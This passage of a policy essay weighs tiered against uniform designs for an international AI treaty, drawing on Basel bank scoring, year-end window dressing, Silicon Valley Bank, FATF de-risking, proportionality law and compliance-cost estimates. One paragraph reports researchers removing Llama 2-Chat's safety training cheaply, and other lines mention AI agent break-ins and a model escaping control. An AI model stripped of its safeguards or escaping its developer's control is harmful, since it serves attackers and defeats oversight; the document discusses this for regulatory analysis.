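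AI changes much faster than chemical weapons or reactors. If an AI treaty took 22 years to update its list of dangerous capabilities, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with its schedules, the list would be out of date for most of that time. A uniform prohibition partly solves this problem because it covers new dangers without an update. It works best when everyone can recognise a violation afterwards, as with a gas attack. A ban on training models that might escape control would be much harder to enforce.

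The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

Finke asks how much warning the members of an agreement limiting training compute would need if an outsider started to catch up. He recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. The notice period would matter less for a treaty that required only disclosure. If the United States left, other governments would lose its companies' reports, but they would not have held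 back their own developers in the meantime.

A further difference is how much governments fear the technology. Finke argues that states accepted IAEA inspections, which were unprecedentedly intrusive, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that the members of an AI agreement would be about as worried as governments were in the 1960s. He defends this partly by arguing that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably share that fear, but this is little evidence of whether they will be willing to negotiate.

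Disclosure is a smaller concession than giving up a weapon, so it may take less fear to get governments to agree to it. But governments adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only after the Chernobyl disaster, and did so within five months of it. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency mechanism for AI incidents in September, after break-ins by AI agents over the summer, but according to VOA it was still not operating in mid-November.

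## Tiers in financial regulation

Large banks have had tiered international rules since 2011 without a treaty. The standards have no legal force of their own, but most of the world's biggest banks have to follow them because governments copied them into national law. If the United States and China won't ratify an AI treaty, negotiators might try this approach instead.

### Standards that governments turn into law

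The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the main international standards for bank regulation. Central bank governors from the large industrial economies set it up at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed during a working day and left foreign banks unpaid. Its members are now 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States and China. Under its charter, the Committee's decisions have no legal force, though members commit to applying the standards at home.

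The EU makes the Basel Committee's standards binding through legislation, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, does so through its own regulations. The American rule, as reprinted on CustomsMobile, a site that carries federal regulations, classes a bank's parent company as globally important if the company's score "equals or exceeds 130 basis points". That threshold comes directly from the Basel Committee, but an American bank that ignores the resulting duties breaks American law.

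The Basel Committee reviews its members' rules and grades them on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports the second-highest grade. A bad grade has no legal consequence. In 2014 the Committee found the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU kept the main exemptions that had led to that grade.

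Access to foreign markets gives governments a stronger reason to comply. Since 1991, American law has required the Federal Reserve to consider, before a foreign bank opens a branch, whether the bank's home authorities properly supervise the whole group. Banks from a country with weak supervision can therefore lose business in New York, much as an uncertified country would lose trade under Trager and colleagues' proposal for AI.

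Skipping ratification doesn't always save time. The Basel Committee agreed the last part of Basel III, its post-crisis reforms, in December 2017. American regulators did not propose rules to apply it until July 2023, and Britain postponed most of it to January 2027.

### How the largest banks get their scores

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created in 2009, publishes a yearly list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world economy. According to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), the first group dates from November 2011.

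A bank on the list must have more capital than the minimum required of every bank. Capital is shareholders' money, which can absorb losses without a bankruptcy. Regulators express this surcharge as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total of the bank's loans and investments in which riskier ones count for more.

The table combines score ranges from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* with the list of 25 November 2026, as given in the Hungarian news report *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (Portfolio, 2026).

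| Surcharge | Score (basis points) | Banks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 530–629 | None |
| 2.5% | 430–529 | JPMorgan Chase |
| 2.0% | 330–429 | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 1.5% | 230–329 | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1.0% | 130–229 | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, ING, Mitsubishi UFJ (MUFG), Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

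The Committee leaves the top bucket empty to discourage JPMorgan from growing into it. If a bank enters it, the Committee will add a higher bucket at 4.5%.

Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that only two banks changed places in 2026, with BNP Paribas moving up and MUFG moving down. He also notes that the Federal Reserve sets the surcharges for American banks by its own method, which usually produces higher surcharges than the international one. JPMorgan's was 4.5% in 2025. The international figure is a minimum that a stricter government can exceed.

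The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the scoring. Five categories each count for a fifth of the total:

- size
- cross-border activity
- connections with other financial firms
- how hard it would be for other banks to take over its services, such as payments
- complexity, which includes its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate).

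Within each category, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of at least 75 large banks and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 basis points for size. The final score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number.

A worked example in the Basel Committee's 2019 version of the rules shows how one detail, a cap on a single scoring category, can lower a bank's surcharge. A hypothetical bank holds 20% of the client assets held by the sample banks. This raises its score for hard-to-replace services to 837, but the Committee caps that category at 500. The bank's overall score is therefore 283, which carries a surcharge of 1.5%. Without the cap, it would score about 350 and face a surcharge of 2.0%.

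The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely that failure is. A reckless bank and a cautious one with the same figures therefore get the same surcharge. Supervisors can depart from the formula in exceptional cases, but only with documented evidence about the bank's impact. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the surcharge than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger one to raise it than to lower it. This makes it harder for a government to favour its own bank or burden a rival's.

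A much larger group of banks only has to disclose. National authorities should require every bank with exposures above €200 billion to publish the figures used to calculate its score, even if its score is far too low for the list.

### Six basis points and $5 billion

A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 335 would have a surcharge of 2.0%, or $20 billion. If it lowered its score by less than 2%, to 329, the surcharge would fall to 1.5%, and the bank would need $5 billion less capital.

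It could do this with derivatives alone. According to the Basel Committee, the sample banks had privately traded derivatives with a notional value of about €716 trillion at the end of 2024. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, and it is far larger than the money at risk. Suppose our bank has 4.5% of the total, about €32 trillion. The formula gives these derivatives a weight of one-fifteenth, so they contribute about 30 of the bank's 335 points. If the bank cuts them by a fifth, or €6.4 trillion, its score falls by about six points. It can let contracts expire or cancel offsetting ones in December, then write new ones in January.

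The timing also helps the bank. Under the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers*, a bank that moves up a tier has 12 months to find the extra capital, but one that moves down should get immediate relief unless its national authority delays it. Some banks gain nothing from moving down, because their home country imposes a separate surcharge for domestic importance and the higher of the two applies.

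The bank saves $5 billion because the surcharge jumps between buckets. If the surcharge instead rose steadily, by half a percentage point per 100 points of score, a six-point fall would save this bank $300 million. Partly for this reason, the Federal Reserve proposed in 2023 to reduce the steps in American surcharges from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1.

### What banks do in December

Banks shrink at the end of the year. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly systemic importance scores for 166 large EU banks from late 2014 to early 2020. At the time, ten of the twelve figures used to calculate the score, with 87% of the weight, covered only a single day at the end of the bank's financial year.

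The G-SIBs' estimated scores fell by nearly 20 points on average at year-end, and some fell by more than 70. Other large banks shrank too, but much less. Garcia and colleagues calculate that without the year-end dip, three more banks would have joined the list in at least one year and ten would have been in a higher bucket. Together these 13 banks saved about €31 billion of capital a year.

This doesn't prove that the surcharge caused the dip. Some taxes and levies also depend on year-end figures, and customers may do less business over Christmas. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, addressed this by comparing banks with different incentives. Their data covered 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022, including several years before the surcharges began in 2016. Fifteen of the banks were usually no more than 40 points below a threshold,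 so a small rise in their score could increase their surcharge. The other 55 were above a threshold or far from one.

Before 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the 55 banks kept making cuts of about that size, while the 15 increased theirs to more than 20% in 2019. After allowing for differences such as size and business model, Naylor and colleagues attribute an extra 8 percentage points of the 15 banks' cut to the surcharge. This is roughly €30 trillion of notional value each year, or about 5% of the world total.

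The €30 trillion is less certain than the difference between the groups. The paper's formula adds a quarter's gaps from the quarters before and after it, but divides by the average of those two quarters, so it would record a 10% dip as 20%. Another remark in the paper fits a formula without this doubling, so the mistake may be only in the printed version. Either way, only the 15 banks changed their behaviour when the surcharge arrived.

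Banks just above a threshold shrank less than those just below. Naylor and colleagues suspect that the banks just above expected supervisors to use their discretion to put them back in the higher bucket. If so, a little discretion can work quite well to prevent gaming of a numerical threshold, at least when companies believe officials will use it.

Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found a similar result for large banks in several jurisdictions over eight years. G-SIBs cut their exposures at year-end about twice as strongly as other banks and also rebuilt them more strongly in January.

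Finadium reports that in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed calculating scores from averages over the whole year. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* adds that the Committee preferred daily averages to monthly or quarterly ones. To lower its score, a bank would have to do less business all year.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Banks too small for the global list can also cause a crisis. After the 2008 crash, Congress required stricter supervision of American banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to treat groups between $100 billion and $250 billion. The next year the Federal Reserve gave most of them less frequent stress tests and lighter liquidity rules, which require a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to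 survive heavy withdrawals.

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $212 billion three years later. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank that morning. Two days later the government, fearing a wider panic, guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion in assets.

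Silicon Valley Bank was small by international standards. With $212 billion in assets, it would have scored about 20 points for size in 2022, while a bank needs an average of 130 across the five categories to join the global list of systemically important banks.

In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but also the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed and had been slow to make the bank fix them. It attributed part of the supervisory failure to the changes that followed the 2018 law, which had lowered requirements and encouraged supervisors to be less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023,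 though Barr conceded that stricter rules might not have saved it.

Michelle Bowman, another governor of the Federal Reserve, objected that a single board member had overseen the review on a short timetable, and she called for an independent review. She attributed the failure to poor management and supervision, and thought it did not justify tougher rules for every bank of similar size. Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes, also denied that they were to blame.

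Their case is fairly strong. Supervisors already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses and had the power to act on them. More frequent stress tests might not have helped much either, because the Federal Reserve's main scenarios in those years assumed that interest rates would fall. No ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to lose most of its deposits in two days. But under the old threshold, the bank would have been 17% short of a legal requirement and would have had to explain the shortfall to its supervisor. The higher threshold probably made the bank weaker and its supervisors slower to act, but nobody can show that the old one would have prevented the failure.

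### One set of rules for every country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, chose a more uniform design. More than 200 jurisdictions, including Luxembourg and Malawi, have committed to the same 40 Recommendations, which are not legally binding either. The differences come from the "risk-based approach" in the first Recommendation, under which countries and banks should do more where the risk of money laundering is high and may do less where it is low.

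Assessors from other countries check both a country's laws and how well they work in practice. FATF updates two public lists three times a year. The grey list contains countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring. FATF asks all governments to apply extra checks or stronger countermeasures to countries on the black list. At the end of 2025, that list contained Iran, Myanmar and North Korea.

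A listing has no direct legal effect on the country, but foreign banks react to it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP on average after a country joins the grey list. The list is less of a threat to large economies. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but it never went on the grey list.

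The uniform text also hurt people it was not aimed at. Checking a poor customer costs a bank roughly as much as checking a rich one, and banks have paid large fines for checking too little. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012, partly because Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. But no regulator fines a bank for turning away an honest customer. If a small account earns the bank $40 a year and a thorough check costs $100, closing the account makes business sense, even if the customer is almost certainly harmless.

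Many banks made that decision. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which many Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction. Banks also cut ties with other banks, and the number of active cross-border banking relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Smaller and poorer countries had few alternatives when they lost these relationships.

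The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) had said since 2014 that banks should judge customers case by case instead of dropping whole groups. In February 2025 it revised its standard to require measures "proportionate" to the risk, instead of "commensurate" with it. Countries must now allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Supervisors should also take account of what a bank already does to reduce risk, so that banks don't overcomply. Banks can still be fined for doing too little, so it is too early to know whether they will take back the customers they dropped.

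FATF has also moved towards tiers of countries. In its current round of assessments, it prioritises its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors above $10 billion for closer review, which can lead to a listing. It does not normally put the least developed countries under closer review unless they pose a significant risk.

### What an AI agreement could borrow

The route from a non-binding standard to national law could work for AI. A committee of AI regulators could agree on a common incident form and a compute threshold, and each member could put them into its own law without ratifying a treaty. The pressure on reluctant governments would have to come from market access, as it does in banking. That pressure would be weaker at first, because a foreign bank needs access to New York more than an American developer needs access to any single foreign market.

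Drafters can also copy the remedies for year-end shrinkage. Training compute accumulates over a run, so a developer can't hide it for a day. But if a treaty counted the chips a company controls on 31 December, the company could end its cloud rentals on the 30th and renew them on 2 January. Averaging the count over the year would prevent this. Smaller steps between tiers are harder to copy because a company either files an incident report or doesn't, but a regulator could vary the frequency of audits gradually.

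FATF's experience is relevant to any rule that makes developers check their customers. If a developer faces a large fine for serving a terrorist but no penalty for refusing clinics, it will refuse clinics in countries where checks are difficult. A treaty could define a short, cheap check for low-risk customers and state that a company meets its duty by completing it.

Basel's scoring would be much harder to transfer. A score based on market share keeps the upper tier small because the shares can't add up to more than 100%. At most 76 banks could reach 130 points, whereas a fixed compute threshold may cover more than 200 models by 2030. But the Committee can calculate shares only because every large bank reports similar figures from audited accounts. AI developers have no agreed way to count compute, and many keep their totals secret. Shares also don't measure absolute danger, since a developer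 with 1% of the world's AI compute in 2030 may have far more compute than the market leader has today.

Supervisory judgement also depends on experience. American federal examiners have inspected banks since the 1860s, and teams of supervisors monitor the largest banks all year. The EU's AI Office dates from 2024. Its staff may recognise an obvious attempt to stay below a threshold, but companies have little evidence so far of how it would use its discretion.

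Silicon Valley Bank collapsed despite good accounts and experienced supervisors. Its published accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to keep, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity, and its auditor approved the accounts two weeks before the collapse. The losses were public, but nobody was required to act on them. By contrast, American regulators have had to take set steps since 1991 when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. A disclosure treaty could include a similar rule, for example that a regulator that receives a report of a model escaping its developer's control must decide within ten days whether to restrict the model, and give reasons if it does not.

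## The argument from proportionality

Supporters of a tiered AI treaty worry that uniform duties would burden small firms that could do little harm. They call their principle proportionality, a word that courts and regulators use in different ways. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) added "proportionate" to its anti-money-laundering standard partly out of a similar concern, because banks were dropping harmless customers.

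### A court's test and a regulator's rule

In 1958, Germany's Constitutional Court heard the case of a pharmacist whom Bavaria had refused a licence because the area already had enough pharmacies. The court struck down the rule, since Bavaria could protect public health in less drastic ways. Galetta (2021) traces the structured test that German courts now use to this judgment. Judges ask three questions:

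- Is the measure suitable, meaning that it can actually help to achieve its aim?
- Is it necessary, or would something less restrictive work as well?
- Is it balanced, so that the burden is acceptable given what the public gains?

EU law contains the same principle. According to Lenaerts (2021), in *Proportionality as a matrix principle promoting the effectiveness of EU law*, a public authority may not do more than its aim requires. Judges usually ask only whether an EU measure is "manifestly disproportionate", but a member state normally has to choose the least restrictive means (*Proportionality in EU Law*, 2017). The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Principle of Proportionality* reports complaints since the 1990s that the EU's Court of Justice neglects the question of balance and leaves EU institutions too much discretion.

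A uniform treaty that made the Dutch discharge-letter firm repeat OpenAI's bioweapons tests would do badly on all three questions, because testing by OpenAI alone would achieve the same aim. But if the EU copied the treaty into a regulation, the firm would probably have to show that the duty was manifestly disproportionate, which is difficult. The legal test can remove the most excessive duties in a uniform treaty, but it doesn't require governments to negotiate a tiered one.

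Regulators use "proportionality" more loosely than courts do, to mean that the burden of a rule should match the risk. Belfield, for example, wants oversight to be proportionate so that low-risk training runs are "not unnecessarily caught and slowed". Courts normally use their proportionality test to decide whether a burden is too heavy, but a regulator who matches burden to risk may also conclude that a company's duties are too light.

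### Why bind only frontier developers?

The case for tiers relies mainly on the regulator's rule. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A few frontier developers create most of the severe risk that crosses borders.
2. Disclosure has fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms.
3. Voluntary codes and domestic law can handle the remaining risks.
4. Therefore, only frontier developers should have binding international duties.

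*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) observes that the most carefully designed proposals target firms that both take the biggest risks and can best afford to comply. A compute threshold does this fairly well because only well-funded companies can afford training runs large enough to cross it. CSIS notes that the frontier laws in California and New York likewise place obligations only on model developers.

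The conclusion that binding disclosure should apply only to frontier developers depends on voluntary codes and domestic law being good enough for other firms. Concentrated risk and high fixed costs are reasons to give frontier developers more duties than other firms, but they don't show that the other firms should have none.

### Capable models and risky uses

Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less convincing if scaling laws began to fail, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. More companies could then build dangerous models. Even if frontier development stays concentrated, the people who use a model also affect how much harm it does.

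A Spanish bank that uses OpenAI's best model to decide who gets a loan might wrongly refuse people, perhaps because the model treats their postcode as a sign that they won't repay. OpenAI's report on bioweapons tests would not reveal this. The bank chooses the data, writes the instructions and decides what score leads to a refusal, so it is in the best position to find the mistake. The harm could be serious for applicants, but most of it would stay in Spain. The case does not contradict the premise about severe cross-border risk, although a disclosure duty on OpenAI would do little for the applicants.

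A small firm that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model is harder to fit into the argument. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with one graphics chip and less than $200. The modified model refused about 1% of harmful requests. A firm that did this to a much more capable model could sell hacking help to customers anywhere.

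Supporters of tiers can reply that the danger began with the company that released the weights. A treaty could require that company to test, before release, what its model can do without safeguards. This is a good answer for future models above the threshold, but it doesn't address weights that are already public, and the firm selling the hacking model would still have no duties under the treaty.

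Finally, a regional electricity company might let an AI agent switch power lines on and off, even if the agent runs on a small model far below any proposed threshold. In November 2006, a German grid operator switched off a line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines became overloaded, and about 15 million households in several countries lost power. People made that mistake, but an agent could make a similar one. The company would therefore create a severe cross-border risk by deploying an ordinary model. If such cases are common, they contradict the premise.

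| Case | Capability of the model | Risk of the use | Where the harm would fall | Who can best prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting discharge letters | Frontier | Moderate | One hospital's patients | The hospital and its supplier |
| Deciding on loans | Frontier | High | Mostly one country | The bank |
| Selling a model without safeguards | High | Severe | Anywhere | The original developer before release, then the firm |
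| Switching power lines | Modest | Severe | Every country on the grid | The electricity company |

A model's capability and the risk of its use are separate, and training compute indicates only capability. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports a related objection from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which warned that relying on compute costs could mislabel harmless systems and overlook smaller models with real risks.

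Supporters of tiers are probably right to assume that most deployers are lower-risk. But a treaty that treats every deployer as lower-risk could miss a few very dangerous ones, much as American regulators underestimated the danger from Silicon Valley Bank because of its size.

### What the EU requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act bases its rules for general-purpose models on capability and a separate set of rules on use. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including credit assessment, employment, education and critical infrastructure. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the Act covers deployers, importers and distributors as well as providers, so the Spanish bank has binding duties even though it has never trained a model.

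Under Article 26, the bank must follow the provider's instructions, have competent staff oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep records, and tell applicants that it uses AI to help decide on their loans. Under Article 27, it must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before it starts using the system. The electricity company has most of the Article 26 duties if its agent is a safety component of the network, but the Act exempts critical infrastructure from the rights assessment. The firm selling the hacking model may escape both sets of rules, because its product isn't on the list of high-risk uses and removing safeguards takes too little compute to make the firm a new provider of the model.

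The bank's duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force a week earlier and postponed them. According to National Law Review, the rules for Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026), written before the amendment passed, listed the deployer duties in Articles 26 and 27 among those that would move to that date.

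*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. That later date would apply to the discharge-letter program if regulators classed it as a medical device that needs outside approval. If they didn't, the program would probably be outside the high-risk rules.

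Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission published new draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems at about the same time as the Omnibus. A deployer may therefore know when the rules begin but be unsure whether they apply to it.

Maximum fines also depend on size. A large deployer faces the same limit as a provider of general-purpose models, the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with €20 million in turnover could pay at most €600,000. A treaty could likewise keep a duty binding on small deployers but reduce the penalty.

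### What disclosure costs

The argument about fixed costs is partly arithmetic. Suppose a full set of frontier disclosure duties costs any company $5 million a year, a figure invented for this example.

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | $5 million | 25% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $20 billion | $5 million | 0.025% |

The smallest company would pay a thousand times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest. A cost of 25% of revenue could easily put the smallest company out of business, while the biggest would hardly notice a cost of 0.025%.

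Estimates of compliance costs are scarce, and several come from people with a position in the debate. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament had proposed these rules, but they didn't become the final law. The Future Society used its results to recommend stricter rules than those under negotiation.

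Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, is more sceptical of AI regulation. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), he asked leading language models to read an early version of the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025) collects official figures from BIS, on its 2024 proposal that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter, and from economists who analysed rules on risk assessments under California's consumer privacy law. *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) explains the cost estimates that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, helped prepare for the European Commission.

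| Source of the estimate | Who would pay | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Future Society | Developer of a general-purpose model | About €820,000 per model at 10²⁴ FLOP; €1.4 million at 10²⁶ |
| Rinehart, using language models | Frontier developer under the early RAISE bill | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |
| BIS | Up to 15 developers or owners of large computing clusters | 5,000 hours a year in total |
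| CEPS, for the Commission | Provider of a high-risk system with no quality management system | €193,000–330,000 to set one up, then €71,400 a year |
| Economists working for California | Ordinary business using personal data in risky ways | 120 hours in the first year, or about $6,800 |

The Future Society's figures support the claim that larger developers can bear the cost more easily. As training compute rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated investment in a model rises about 33-fold, from €61 million to €2 billion, while the compliance cost rises 1.7-fold. The compliance cost falls from 1.34% of the investment to 0.07%. These figures exclude safety work that developers already did, and the cost of external tests is partly a guess based on other industries, because no mature market for such tests existed.

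The assumed $5 million is plausible for a frontier developer that releases several models a year, but it is far too high for most other firms. Even the top of Rinehart's range, 2,810 hours, would cost about $283,000 at the wage that California's economists assumed for lawyers, or 1.4% of revenue for a firm with $20 million in revenue. But outside lawyers charge much more, and an estimate in hours may not include the price of audits.

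Official estimates have often been unreliable too. Rinehart cites a 2018 US Government Accountability Office review that found agencies had underestimated the cost of one form by as much as $270 million and overestimated the time needed for another by more than 12 million hours. Several industry groups told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low.

People also disagree about which costs to count. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product under the proposed AI Act. CEPS replied that this was probably the sum of CEPS's own highest set-up estimate and a year's maintenance. Only a provider without a quality management system would pay that much, and a deployer wouldn't need such a system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff considered it misleading to include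 the system's cost because most companies making AI already had one. A medical device manufacturer may already have one, but a new firm with 50 employees could well have to start from nothing. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* puts the initial cost for a firm of that size at €320,000 to €600,000, which is 3% to 6% of revenue if the firm earns €10 million a year.

The strongest financial argument for tiers may be the number of deployers. California's economists counted 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law. If each had to do a risk assessment costing $6,800, the total for the first year would be about $350 million. By comparison, ten frontier developers paying $5 million each would spend $50 million in total. A duty on deployers therefore needs a benefit that justifies its total cost to the economy, even if each deployer pays little.

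A duty can be proportionate even if it costs a firm a large share of its revenue. Suppose a small firm selling a hacking model earns $20 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, which is an expected damage of $10 million a year. If disclosure cost the firm $5 million a year and halved the risk, it would prevent $5 million in expected damage, as much as it cost. Weighing cost against risk would then justify the duty even if the firm couldn't afford it.

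Small firms don't always want lighter rules either. When the European Commission consulted on simplifying the EU's digital laws in 2025, many small-business associations asked it to keep essential rules that let their members compete on equal terms, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

AI may also make compliance cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to run safety tests, compile reports and monitor for incidents, and they suggest that some laws take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Cheaper compliance would help small firms most. But someone would have to judge whether the software's reports were reliable, and a frontier developer could use its own model to report on itself. Postponing incident reporting until it becomes cheap would also be risky, since the most serious incidents might happen before then.

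### Can codes and domestic law handle the rest?

Voluntary codes seem to work best with outside checks and a credible threat of regulation, so domestic law would have to handle most of the serious harms that deployers cause.

Human-rights advocates have good reasons to want common minimum duties instead. A person wrongly refused a loan or a benefit suffers the same harm whether the model was trained with 10²² or 10²⁶ FLOP. Most states have already promised, in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, to protect everyone against discrimination. On this view, people's ability to challenge an AI system's decision shouldn't depend on whether their parliament has passed an AI law.

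Proportionality can support the case of people affected by AI systems as well as that of companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidelines on assessing the proportionality of measures* explain that a law limiting privacy or data protection must be both necessary and proportionate. In 2020, a court in The Hague applied a similar principle to SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to flag possible welfare fraud by combining data from different agencies. Although SyRI was nothing like a frontier model, the court found that the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life, and the government had to stop using it.

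Supporters of domestic law can point to the same case. The Dutch court needed no AI treaty because it could apply the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. National rules can also be more specific than a treaty. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. An Indian regulator might check loan software for caste bias, which a Dutch regulator would be much less likely to look for. Governments can also regulate foreign companies. In 2022, for example, Kenya began to require digital lenders to be licensed, and several of them had foreign backers.

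This argument is convincing for loans in a country with a capable regulator and independent courts. Where those are missing, a voluntary code gives a rejected applicant very little recourse. A treaty could require the government to name an authority that hears complaints, and other states could ask whether that authority exists, though the treaty would not create good courts. The Council of Europe Convention partly does this, but it lets each state decide how to deal with private companies.

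Domestic law works less well for the electricity company, because one country's regulator sets the rules but households in other countries can lose power. European grid operators already have common binding rules for this reason. In regions without such rules, neighbouring governments may need an agreement about electricity more than one about AI, but the electricity agreement would still have to cover AI agents.

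### A short minimum for everyone

An AI treaty could copy the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a short set of duties for all organisations using AI and added disclosure duties for frontier developers. This would give governments an option between full duties for everyone and voluntary codes for all deployers. New York's RAISE Act also sets common duties and adds more for the largest developers it covers, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

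The common part might require each state to do three things:

- prohibit anyone from knowingly using or modifying an AI system to help build weapons of mass destruction or attack essential services
- require organisations to report when an AI system they run contributes to a death or seriously disrupts an essential service
- ensure that people know when AI played a substantial part in a decision about their credit, work or benefits, and can ask a person to review it.

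The cost argument is much weaker against duties like these. A prohibition costs an honest firm almost nothing, and a firm without a serious incident has no report to file. If a report took ten hours at the average wage used in California's risk-assessment estimate, it would cost $564, or less than 0.003% of a $20 million firm's revenue. Human reviews would cost more, especially for a bank with many rejected applicants.

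States could lighten these duties further for small deployers without making them voluntary. Colorado's law on high-risk AI, as passed in 2024, excused some deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from writing their own impact assessments. To qualify, a deployer had to use the system as the developer intended, without training it on the deployer's own data, and publish the developer's assessment. The Dutch firm trains its open-weight model further on medical text, so its hospital customers might be able to rely on an assessment that the firm itself has to write.

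Under this minimum, the Spanish bank would have to tell applicants about its model and review disputed refusals. The firm selling the hacking model would break the law if it knowingly helped a customer attack a hospital, although prosecutors might struggle to prove what it knew. The electricity company would have to report a blackout, but only after it happened.

For uses like this, negotiators could add a second way to qualify for the upper tier, based on use instead of compute. A company that wanted to give an AI agent control over a cross-border power grid would first have to test the agent and report the results to its regulator. The list of such uses would have to be short, because each addition could bring thousands of companies into the upper tier and recreate the problem of cost.

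Supporters of a purely tiered treaty could object that even a short list of minimum rules would grow. One government would want to add rules on deepfakes, another on children's chatbots, and negotiators could spend years on matters that have little to do with catastrophic risk. If they kept the text vague to avoid this, states would interpret it differently, and the minimum would not be uniform in practice.

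This objection is strongest against notice and human review, because the harm usually stays within one country and national rules can be more precise. There is a better case for including incident reporting in the treaty. A fault that causes a death in one hospital may exist in every hospital that uses the same model, including those abroad, and foreign governments can't act on it until somebody tells them.

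## The argument about regulatory capture

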